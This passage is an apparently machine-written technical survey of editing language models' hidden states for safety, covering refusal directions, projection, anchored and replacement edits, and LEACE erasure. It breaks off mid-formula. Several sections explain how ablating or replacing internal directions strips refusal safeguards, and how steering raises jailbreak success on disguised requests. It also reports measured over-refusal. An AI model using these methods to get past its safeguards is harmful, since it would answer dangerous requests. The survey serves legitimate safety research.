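# Steering away from harm or toward a safe counterpart: interventions on a language model's internal representations

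## Hidden states, directions and the two kinds of intervention

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This later training targets the model's outputs, making some answers more likely and others less likely. Other safety methods act on the numbers inside the network. Researchers look for an internal pattern that accompanies harmful behaviour and change it, either each time the model runs or once, by editing the model itself.

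These methods differ in what they do with a harmful internal state. Removal methods delete the harmful component, subtract it, or push the state away from its original position, without specifying where the state should end up. Replacement methods move the state to one already associated with safe behaviour. Both use the same few geometric ideas.

### Hidden states and directions

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, typically several thousand, and passes the list up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues set out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024):

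h (next layer) = h + attention + MLP

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, whose value at one layer for one token is the hidden state h. A change made at layer 15 therefore stays in the total that later layers take as input. After the last layer, the model converts h into a probability for every possible next token.

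A hidden state is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many properties of text seem to correspond to directions in that space. In the classic example from older word vectors, king minus queen gives roughly the same vector as man minus woman, so subtracting this one "gender" vector from the first word of either pair gives approximately the second.

The model's last step suggests why. The model has a vector u for each word in its vocabulary and scores the word by the dot product h·u, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal h·(u_queen − u_king). If a change of gender shifts these log-odds by about the same amount in many contexts, it must also move h by about the same amount along u_queen − u_king in those contexts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves a version of this idea for a simplified model of language, in which linear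 structure results from learning next-word probabilities and does not depend on the architecture.

How far this idea holds is less settled than its popularity suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and evidence for one property in one model does not carry over to another. The proofs also cover only the last layer, whereas steering for sentiment or against toxicity works best in the middle of the network. A researcher who wants to use a direction that represents harm therefore has to show that it works in the specific model and layer.

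### A direction from two averages

The usual way to estimate a direction is a difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful texts and a set of benign ones, record the hidden state at the same layer and token position each time, average each set, and subtract:

r = μ_harm − μ_safe

Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector s. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They note that r gives both the direction in which the averages differ and the distance between them. Some of the operations below use both, and others use only the direction.

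The recipe also works on answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) starts from 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and averages the hidden states over all the tokens of each answer before subtracting. Using the same prompt for both answers removes one source of accidental difference but leaves others, and the researchers warn that their direction may still encode content or style.

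That warning applies to every difference in means, since the subtraction picks up whatever separates the two sets of texts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at the last token of each instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, the projections onto that direction mostly tracked which token ended the instruction. In the paper's data, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The researchers stopped using the direction as a point of comparison.

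A direction can also change a behaviour without being a good detector of it. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which steering vectors changed a behaviour but were poor at classifying it. So successful steering does not prove that a vector represents what its label suggests.

### Subtracting, projecting and translating

Three operations recur throughout this field. In each, h is the old state and h' the new one.

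- Subtraction: h' = h − αr, where the experimenter picks the strength α.
- Projection: h' = h − (h·s)s, which sets the component along s to zero and leaves the rest alone.
- Translation: h' = h + (μ_safe − μ_harm), which carries the average harmful state onto the average benign one.

A two-dimensional example shows how projection and translation differ. Suppose the benign states average (2,1) and the harmful ones (6,1), so that r = (4,0) and s = (1,0). A harmful state at (7,3) has a component of 7 along s. Removing that component by projection gives (0,3), while translation adds (−4,0) and gives (3,3).

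Benign states in this example are near 2 on the first axis. Projection moves the state to 0, which is as far below the benign average as a harmful state at 4 would be above it, and the result may be typical of neither class. Translation moves the state from one unit above the harmful average to one unit above the benign average, so it keeps its offset from the average and ends up near the benign states.

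With α = 1, subtraction and translation are the same arithmetic. The difference between removal and replacement is small here and depends on how the experimenter sets the strength. At α = 3, which someone might choose because it suppresses the behaviour more reliably, the state moves to (−5,3), far outside both groups.

Translation also has a drawback when the edit reaches benign states. It would send one at (2,1) to (−2,1), whereas projection would send it to (0,1). *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines steering as a map that changes only the harmful class, which requires some way of telling the classes apart. Under that definition, it proves that translation moves the states least, in average squared distance, among all affine maps (a matrix times h, plus a constant) that give the two classes the same mean. But translation doesn't change how widely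 the states spread, so if harmful states are more spread out than benign ones, a nonlinear classifier may still tell them apart after the shift.

Singh and colleagues also explain why erasing a concept can backfire. In the example, projection moves both class means to (0,1). A model whose states no longer separate toxic from non-toxic text may write more toxic text, because nothing keeps its states on the non-toxic side. LEACE, a more refined form of erasure, also removes this separation by design.

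The trouble with zero has a direct remedy, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, worked out. They argue that zero is not a meaningful default, because typical states often lie far from it and the usual level of most behaviours is not "none". Their edit projects the component out and then puts back its average value on a reference class:

h' = h − (h·s)s + (μ_safe·s)s

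In the example, this gives (2,3). They tried both versions on a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Plain projection made it produce strings of digits and fragments, while the corrected edit gave readable sentences. Projection had a milder effect in Llama 2, and Arditi and colleagues used plain projection to remove refusal from 13 chat models with little loss of other abilities. Whether projection disrupts a model depends on where its benign states lie along s, which differs between models.

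In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of several interventions and found a consistent pattern. The model's leaning toward the target concept first rises in proportion to the strength and then levels off, while its ability to produce a valid answer peaks near zero strength and declines on either side. They attribute the decline to states moving away from the region they occupy in normal use, since the later layers have only learned to process states from that region. This assumption fits their curves well, but they did not observe the region itself.

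At best, these edits bring the model's internal state near benign states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered state almost surely matches no state that a prompt can produce. The same is true of almost every point in the space, because prompts are countable and the space is continuous, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a small mismatch does harm. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives some evidence on that question. On simple tasks such as counting days from Monday, steering in a straight line left the region of natural states, while steering along a curve fitted to that region gave outputs closer to the model's ordinary ones.

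### Editing at run time, editing the weights, retraining

An intervention can be made in one of three places. A run-time edit changes h during each use of the model but does not change the stored weights. The operator, or anyone else who controls the software, can adjust the edit's strength, apply it only to some inputs, or switch it off.

Some run-time edits have an exact equivalent in the weights. Adding a fixed vector to every state at a layer is the same as changing that layer's bias, the constant it adds anyway, as Xu and colleagues point out. For projection, Arditi and colleagues modify each matrix W that writes into the residual stream:

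W' = W − s sᵀ W

After this edit, no layer can write along s, and the model behaves exactly as it would under run-time projection. A translation meant only for harmful states cannot be made with such a simple edit, because a bias applies to every input.

Retraining is the most flexible of the three. The developer writes a loss (a quantity for training to reduce) that refers to hidden states, and lets training find weights that satisfy it. In outline:

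loss = harm term + λ · |h_new − h_old|² on ordinary text

The second part, the retain loss, penalises any drift of the hidden states on harmless material, and λ sets its weight. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a retain loss that holds the model's output probabilities steady on benign prompts. Removal and replacement differ in the harm term. For removal, it rewards distance from the old harmful state, as circuit breakers do by making the new state orthogonal to the old one, while for replacement it rewards closeness to a chosen target.

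Someone who has a model's weights can undo changes made to them. Chua and colleagues found that further training on roughly 160 harmful examples broke their own defence.

### Four possible destinations

An intervention can move a harmful state to one of four kinds of destination. The table shows each one for the state (7,3). The coordinates of the arbitrary and matched targets are invented for illustration.

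| Destination | What fixes it | Where (7,3) goes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the component to delete, or the place to leave | (0,3) under projection |
| Arbitrary | A vector with no meaning for the model, such as a random one | (−4,8) |
| Generic safe | One reference for all harmful inputs, such as the benign average or a refusal state | (2,1) if moved onto the average, (3,3) if translated |
| Matched | The state that a benign version of the same input produces | (1.5,2.8) |

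Translation counts as a generic target because the same two averages determine the shift for every input, even though each state keeps its own offset. Moving every state onto the average itself is cruder because it discards the second coordinate, which in a real model might encode the topic or language of the request.

A matched target keeps most of that information by construction. It also takes the most work, because a person or program has to supply a benign version of each harmful input, and the quality of those pairs limits the quality of the target. For some requests, the benign version is far from obvious. A question about breaking into a house might be paired with one about getting back into one's own, but a request for an insult aimed at a particular group has no counterpart that close.

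### Three things called "the harmful direction"

At least three directions could be called the harmful or safety direction: one for recognising that a request is harmful, one for refusing, and one for producing harmful text. Papers in this area use the term as if there were only one. Deleting the refusal direction makes a chat model more dangerous, while deleting the direction for producing harmful text would make it safer.

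The main evidence for separating the recognition of harm from refusal comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues. They computed one difference in means at the last token of the user's instruction and another at the end of the whole prompt, after the fixed formatting tokens that close the user's turn. The hidden states at the earlier position reflected whether the request was harmful. At the later position they reflected whether the model would refuse, since harmful requests that it went on to accept clustered with accepted harmless ones.

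Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make the model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test to distinguish them. They appended a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction mostly left the reply at "No". The change to "Certainly" is stronger evidence than the unchanged "No". The reply could stay "No" because the model's judgement stayed the same, or because the refusal direction simply favours words of denial. In a discussion of the work, the researchers agreed that the direction may act at that shallow level. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) offers some independent support from a classification task, where steering against compliance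 made a reasoning model decline to help, and steering against perceived harmfulness made it do the task and label the input safe.

The separation also depends on depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were tightly aligned around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal at layer 27. An edit around layer 12 would therefore affect both.

The third candidate is the production of harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked with individual weights instead of directions. They scored each weight by how much it supported harmful answers, then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of all parameters. Harmful answers fell sharply, even under attacks that bypass refusal, but the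 models could still detect harmful requests, refuse them and explain what was wrong with them. Training on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, so the knowledge had mostly survived. Because the study changed individual weights, it doesn't establish that a single vector for producing harm exists. But its results mean we can't safely assume that a vector for recognising harm would also control its production.

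### Requests and responses

Moving a model's hidden state toward the safe side can make the model safer or less safe, depending on when it is done. While the model reads a request, the difference between harmful and benign states reflects which kind of request it is reading, and refusal depends on that difference. If the state is shifted toward "benign" at this stage, later tokens can still attend to the words of the request, so the model may answer the original question as though it were harmless.

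This can happen by accident. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports on two forms of steering with innocent aims, one toward general compliance and one toward answers in JSON, a data format. In the model's internal space, the first moved 60.8% of harmful prompts across the boundary to the harmless side and the second moved 58.2%, and refusals weakened.

While the model writes its answer, the contrast is between harmful and harmless text. Moving a response state toward the safe side changes the text that follows, as intended. Singh and colleagues reduced toxicity by editing the last hidden state at each step of generation. Response states also offer a second chance to detect harm. Chua and colleagues found that some disguised requests suppressed the harm signal while the model read them, but the signal returned strongly once the model began to write. For requests disguised as computer code,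 it returned only weakly.

The one way a request-state edit could be safe is by replacing the states for the whole request with those of a benign version, so that the model has only the benign version to answer. Most edits change far less than that, only one component at a few positions.

### Measuring what the model can still do

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. A model that outputs only noise gets a perfect score of zero, so every safety figure needs a measure of competence beside it. Each of the common competence measures misses some kinds of lost competence.

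MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and some reasoning across 57 subjects. Because the model only has to pick an option, it may score as before even if it can no longer write a paragraph or follow an instruction. *RARE* (2026) uses only 228 questions, four per subject. That implies a standard error of around three percentage points, which would hide a small real loss.

MT-Bench fills that gap with 80 open questions in eight categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. A second language model usually grades the answers, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) shows that such judges favour longer answers and often prefer the first answer when comparing two side by side. MT-Bench also has only ten questions per category, so it can miss damage confined to one subject.

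Chua and colleagues applied RepBend, a method that retrains harmful states, to the model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 0.764 to 0.763, but its MT-Bench score fell from 0.824 to 0.100, and it refused every harmless prompt in an over-refusal test. Anyone who looked only at MMLU would have missed this damage. These figures come from one group testing a competitor's method, and RepBend lowered Llama's MT-Bench score less.

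The over-refusal test was *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in wording or topic, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It measures whether the model answers, not how good the answer is. Over-refusal can also be mistaken for lost ability on other tests. For example, Orgad and colleagues' pruned models had their largest drop on instruction-following, and inspection showed that they had become more cautious.

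Perplexity is the measure that takes the least compute. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of a reference text, so lower is better. A model can predict this fixed text well and still go wrong when generating a few hundred tokens of its own, because each mistake becomes part of the input for the next step.

Coherence scores rate the text a model generates. Xu and colleagues give an example that should score poorly, a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". No coherence score will flag a fluent falsehood or a well-phrased refusal. Xu and colleagues' own measure does not use a judge. It takes two prepared answers to a prompt, one for and one against the target concept, and treats their total probability as usefulness and the ratio of their probabilities as preference. This separates the two effects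 but assumes that they are independent.

Some damage falls outside all of these. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models on refusal, bias and hallucination, then tested their other behaviours. Scores on social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, fell by as much as 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on questions of everyday morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

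## Removing the refusal direction from chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests as a safeguard. In the best-known experiment on hidden states, Arditi and colleagues projected a single direction out of the hidden states of 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024, and the models almost stopped refusing. This makes the models more dangerous, whereas most methods in this field aim to make them safer. The experiment is still a good first case because it clearly shows what projection changes in a model and what it leaves unchanged, and because later researchers repeated it, replacing the direction instead of removing it.

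### One direction in thirteen models

The 13 models came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without any edit, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Setting the component along the refusal direction s to zero, h' = h − (h·s)s, made them answer most of the requests, and many of the answers were unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

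Arditi and colleagues scored each answer twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a classifier trained to detect harmful text. They needed both scores because a model can stop refusing without producing harmful text. One edited model, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round. Another answered a request for a bomb with roughly a bath bomb recipe, with Epsom salt and essential oils as ingredients.

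Even after the edit, a system prompt could still make Llama-2 7B refuse many harmful requests. The model comes with this standing instruction, which is placed before the conversation and tells it to avoid harmful content. On a second set of harmful requests, the edited model fulfilled 79.9% without the prompt and 22.6% with it. The edited Qwen 7B fulfilled 79.2% with its own system prompt, 75.5% with Llama-2's and 74.8% with none. Arditi and colleagues could not fully explain why the two model families differed.

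They also studied a string of odd characters that, when appended to a harmful request, stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing without any edit to the model. The string reduced the component along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. The attention heads that normally write this component shifted their attention from the request to the string. This is one string in one small model, but it suggests that a prompt attack can have the same internal effect as an edit to the hidden state.

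Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for what it does, but they acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

### What the edited models could still do

Each model was tested on six benchmarks before and after the edit, including MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and TruthfulQA (questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions). The table gives the before and after scores for six of the models.

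| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 → 62.6 | 40.6 → 39.0 | 50.1 → 44.2 |

Outside TruthfulQA, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen 7B was an exception, with significant losses on MMLU and GSM8K. Yi 34B was another, with small losses on MMLU and WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns.

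TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and about three on average. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited version called it "the eternal question" and began to speculate about the government's motives. The edited model presumably still had the knowledge, since MMLU scores barely changed, but it was less likely to contradict the person asking. This fits the earlier finding by Siu and colleagues that suppressing refusal lowered scores on questions of everyday morality.

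These numbers have the usual limitations. On five of the six benchmarks, the model only chooses among given answers, and Arditi and colleagues consider each of their measures flawed. They also measured how well the edited models predicted ordinary text, and projection did less damage there than subtracting the whole difference vector. The two-dimensional example from the previous section suggests a reason, since subtraction moved a typical benign state twice as far as projection did.

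### More than one direction

Later work has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions in 2025 by optimisation instead of averaging. They found families of directions, called cones, in which any direction can control refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These included safety refusals, such as those for hate speech or help with a crime, and refusals unrelated to safety, such as those for questions with missing information or requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and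 0 a right angle. Several pairs were close to a right angle.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones, whichever direction Joad and colleagues added. They had chosen difficult benign prompts, and the model already refused half of them without the intervention. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, another made it briefly express confusion, and others made it talk about law and safety.

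Projection distinguished the directions much better. On a pool that mixed all 11 kinds of refusal, removing the direction for general safety refusals turned only 12.5% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together turned 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% into answers. These results are consistent with the kinds of refusal sharing a common part while each also has a part of its own. Joad and colleagues found further support for this in the two models where they could run an analysis with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features. A small core of features recurred across all the kinds of refusal, and many others appeared in only one or a few.

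These findings are consistent with the 2024 result that removing a single well-chosen direction suppressed most refusals of plainly harmful requests in 13 models. But that direction is not unique, and removing a direction taken from one kind of refusal may leave most other kinds in place. Joad and colleagues' three models are all small, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may have more redundant refusal mechanisms.

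The results from adding the refusal direction matter more to a defender than those from removing it. Pushing every request toward a refusal state is the simplest way to steer toward a generic safe target, and it made Gemma nearly useless on benign prompts. A defender using such a target needs some way to select which requests to steer.

### Zero is not neutral

Projection assumes that zero is a normal value for the component it deletes. The affine concept editing of Marshall and colleagues puts the benign average back instead, so in the running example a harmful state at (7,3) goes to (2,3) and not to (0,3). Their full formula also has a dial for the behaviour:

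h' = h − (h·s)s + (μ_safe·s)s + αr

They choose the constants so that the edited states have the benign average along this axis at α = 0 and the harmful average at α = 1. In the example, (7,3) goes to (2,3) at α = 0 and to (6,3) at α = 1. A benign state at (1,3) goes to the same two points, because the edit discards the old component before setting a new one.

With plain addition, the same setting produces different amounts of refusal for different requests, because adding r moves a benign state from 2 to 6 and a harmful one from 7 to 11. Marshall and colleagues saw this in Llama 3 8B. With addition alone, a setting of zero changes nothing, so the model still refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. With the anchored edit, the setting largely determined whether the model refused, regardless of the prompt. Control was best at settings slightly beyond the two averages, which suggests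 that either the estimated direction or the erasure was imperfect. Replacing simple projection with LEACE, a more thorough erasure method, often gave worse results.

Anchoring also repaired the garbled text that plain projection had produced in the recurrent model Hermes Eagle RWKV. But the prompt in the paper's printed example asked for software to attack computer networks, and the repaired model began a fluent answer. Restoring competence to a model that has lost its safeguard lets it comply with harmful requests, so the broken model would have scored as safer on a count of harmful answers.

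### Removing the harmful component or replacing it

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared removal with replacement directly, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method sorts the hidden states of harmful and benign requests into small regions of nearby points. A region counts as harmful if every request in it is harmful. Since refusal may involve several directions, Rumbelow edits the whole subspace that the averages of the harmful regions span. If P is the projection onto that subspace, c the centre of all the states and b the average of the benign regions, the two edits simplify to:

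- Removal: h' = h − P(h − c)
- Replacement: h' = h − P(h − b)

The second formula is the anchored edit of Marshall and colleagues, extended from one direction to many. The first is milder than the removal Arditi and colleagues used, because it moves the component to the centre of the data instead of to zero. With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, the centre in the running example is (4,1). Removal then moves (7,3) to (4,3), halfway between the classes, and replacement moves it to (2,3).

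The table gives the share of 32 harmful requests that each model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

| Edit to the request states | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Remove the harmful component | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Remove a benign subspace | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Remove random directions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Replace the harmful component with the benign average | 0.88 | 0.91 |

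With 32 requests, a few borderline judgements could shift any of these rates by several points, but could not explain a gap this large. The judge counted an answer only if it supplied the requested content, so the high rates don't come from broken text. At the other layers Rumbelow tried, the same replacement had much less effect, reaching at most 0.22. The edit worked best at different layers from those where harmful and benign requests were easiest to tell apart.

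Two differences between the edits could explain why removal scored zero in Rumbelow's Gemma test, even though Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removal alone in an earlier Gemma of the same size. Arditi and colleagues removed the component throughout the network, while Rumbelow changed only one layer, so later layers could write it back. Their edit also set the component to zero, whereas Rumbelow's moved it only to the centre, where later layers may still have detected enough evidence of harm to trigger a refusal.

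The experiment has no condition that replaces the harmful component with an arbitrary value. It is therefore unclear whether the models needed a benign state to comply, or whether any state far enough from the harmful ones would have worked, provided the models could still process it.

Rumbelow also looked at harmful requests that the unedited models answered. In Llama, 75 of 78 such requests had hidden states in a wholly harmful region, as did 32 of 34 in Gemma. The models had separated these requests from benign ones but answered them anyway, so a hidden state on the harmful side doesn't guarantee a refusal. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps.

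### A benign target can weaken safety

In this test, replacement broke the safeguard more completely than removal did. It moved the model's internal state to a real benign one, as replacement methods are designed to do. But these states represented requests, so the edit removed the reason to refuse and left the harmful question in place.

A defender who edits request states would therefore want to move them toward the state that leads to refusal instead, but the model would then also refuse some harmless requests. A method for moving harmful states onto safe ones is incomplete until it specifies whether it edits the states of requests or of answers.

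Developers can also weaken refusal without meaning to. In *Steering Externalities*, steering for compliance or for JSON output moved most harmful prompts to the harmless side. Compliance steering cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised the share of valid output in Llama-2 7B from 61% to 74%. But the share of plainly harmful requests that models fulfilled also rose, from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3 8B under compliance steering and from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2 7B under JSON steering.

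The JSON result is the more surprising one, since a data format has nothing to do with harm. The edit has the same form as the anchored projection. It sets the component along a "JSON direction" to its average value on prompts that ask for JSON. So a replacement can disturb refusal even when its target comes from harmless prompts. One reason may be that a JSON answer has to open with a bracket, which makes it hard to open with "I'm sorry". *Steering Externalities* found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens, where the model would normally begin an apology.

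The evidence for the shift toward the harmless side is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour, because the researchers counted the prompts that crossed over in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of a single late layer, and t-SNE distorts distances. A small trial suggested that including harmful prompts in the data for the compliance vector reduces the steered model's loss of safety while keeping it useful on benign prompts.

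### Steering against over-refusal

A developer might hope to remove only the unwanted refusals. For example, many models refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, though they should answer. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods for reducing such refusals, in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each method, they checked whether the model kept its general abilities, still refused plainly harmful requests, and still refused harmful requests disguised by other text.

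All five methods in the table have an explicit safeguard. Four learn from examples in which the model correctly refuses something harmful. The fifth computes one direction for false refusals and another for justified ones, removes from the first whatever it shares with the second, and projects out only what remains. The ranges cover all five methods, and each figure after the first is a change from the unedited model.

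| Model | Answers to harmless but suspicious requests | Safe responses, plain harmful requests | Safe responses, disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84, up 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.97, from −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55, down 0.19 to 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84, up 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.88, from −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60, down 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68, up 0.16 to 0.32 | 0.95, from −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92, down 0.08 to 0.15 |
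| Gemma 2B | 0.63, up 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.92, up 0.04 | 0.60, down 0.10 to 0.16 |

The models mostly kept their general abilities. The one significant loss was in Qwen, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.33 under a method that learns its vector directly from compliant answers. In most cases, the models also continued to refuse plainly harmful requests. But every method made every model less resistant to disguised requests, a loss that the first two measures would not have revealed. Projecting out only the false-refusal remainder gave some of the better compromises, but the share of disguised requests that Llama 8B responded to safely still fell by about 25 percentage points.

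A simple threshold model of refusal explains the pattern. Suppose that the chat model refuses whenever a score w·h, computed from its internal state h, exceeds a threshold. Adding a vector αv to every state changes every score by the same amount, α(w·v). Suppose also that the threshold is 4, a plainly harmful request scores 7 and a disguised one scores 5. Steering that lowers both scores by 1.5 leaves the plainly harmful request at 5.5, so the model still refuses it. The disguised request started closer to the threshold and falls to 3.5, so the model answers it.

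The hidden states fit this account. When Goyal and Daumé plotted the states from one layer of Qwen along their two main axes of variation, disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless ones than undisguised harmful requests did. Tuning the vector on known disguises might help, but they warn that any benefit may not carry over to new ones.

The same mechanism would explain why steering made an automated attack more successful in *Steering Externalities*. The attack, which keeps rewording a request, succeeded on 77% of requests to Llama-2 7B without steering, 95% with compliance steering and about 89% with JSON steering.

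### Removing harmfulness instead of refusal

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, tried to make a model safer by removing harmfulness rather than refusal. They divided harm into 55 kinds, from employment scams to weapons. For each kind, they trained a linear probe in Llama-3.1-8B, which is a simple classifier whose weights give a direction. In nearly every layer, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among these 55 directions.

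Projecting out either the dominant direction or all 55 raised the share of safe responses on 100 harmful prompts only from 0.89 to 0.91, a difference of two prompts. MMLU accuracy went from 0.55 to 0.51 with all the directions removed, and to 0.60 with only the dominant one removed. There is no obvious reason why removing a harmfulness direction should improve accuracy, so changes of this size are probably noise.

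Shah and colleagues suggest that the effect was weak because most of the information about harm survived the intervention. After projecting out each probe's direction, they trained new probes on what was left, and these still detected harm with a mean accuracy of about 0.87, compared with 0.90 before. The directions may also have been poor. The researchers trained each probe on ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, and the words that activated the probes most strongly included "say", "top" and "website".

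Pushing states away from harm did more than removing the component. The edit subtracts a multiple of the dominant direction v and then restores the state's original length:

h' = |h| (h − αv) / |h − αv|

At the best setting, all 100 of Llama's responses were safe, and its MMLU score fell only slightly. Against an attack that evolves disguised prompts over many rounds, steering cut the success rate from 0.94 to 0.50. The same attack succeeded every time on Qwen2-7B, with or without steering.

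The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the work of Zhao and colleagues, who made a model refuse harmless requests by steering toward harmfulness. On their account, steering away from harmfulness should make the model treat a harmful request as harmless and answer it, as Rumbelow's replacement did. The edit may have acted mainly on the text the model was writing, or the probes may have detected something other than harmfulness. The steered model may also have refused too much or written badly, which a harm classifier would score as safe and a multiple-choice test would mostly miss. Shah and colleagues report no measure of over-refusal or written quality for the steered model, so their results can't show which of these explanations is right.

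## Erasing a concept and exchanging it for another: LEACE and MidSteer

After Shah and colleagues projected out a probe's direction, new probes could still detect harm. Research on linear concept erasure addresses this problem with an exact condition for when no linear classifier can find a concept in the hidden states, and a formula for the smallest edit that meets the condition. A small change to this formula lets it exchange one concept for another.

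### Linear guardedness

Each text has a label Z, which is 1 if the text has a concept such as toxicity and 0 if it doesn't. A linear classifier predicts Z from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h. The hidden states *linearly guard* the concept if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which ignores h. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions.

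Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that the states guard a concept exactly when the two classes have the same average hidden state. Because the loss is convex, a linear classifier's expected loss can't be lower than it would be if every state were replaced by its class average. If the two averages are equal, this replacement puts every state at the same point, so the classifier can only give a constant answer. Conversely, if the averages differ, putting a little weight on the direction of the difference gives a slightly lower loss than the best constant guess.

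Equal averages also mean zero covariance between h and Z. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For a concept that appears in a share p of the texts, it works out as

Cov(h, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average states with and without the concept. The covariance is therefore the difference in means times a constant, and it vanishes only when the difference does. In the running example, with benign states averaging (2,1) and an equal number of harmful ones averaging (6,1), it is a quarter of (4,0), or (1,0).

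This probably explains Shah and colleagues' result. A probe's weights usually point in a somewhat different direction from the difference in means, because the probe also adjusts for how the states spread. Projecting out the weights then leaves a difference between the class averages, which a new probe can use to find the concept again.

### The smallest edit that erases a concept

Many edits make the covariance zero. The crudest sends every state to the same point and destroys everything else as well. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the affine map that moves the states least:

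minimise the average of |Ah + b − h|², subject to Cov(Ah + b, Z) = 0

The solution is

h' = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

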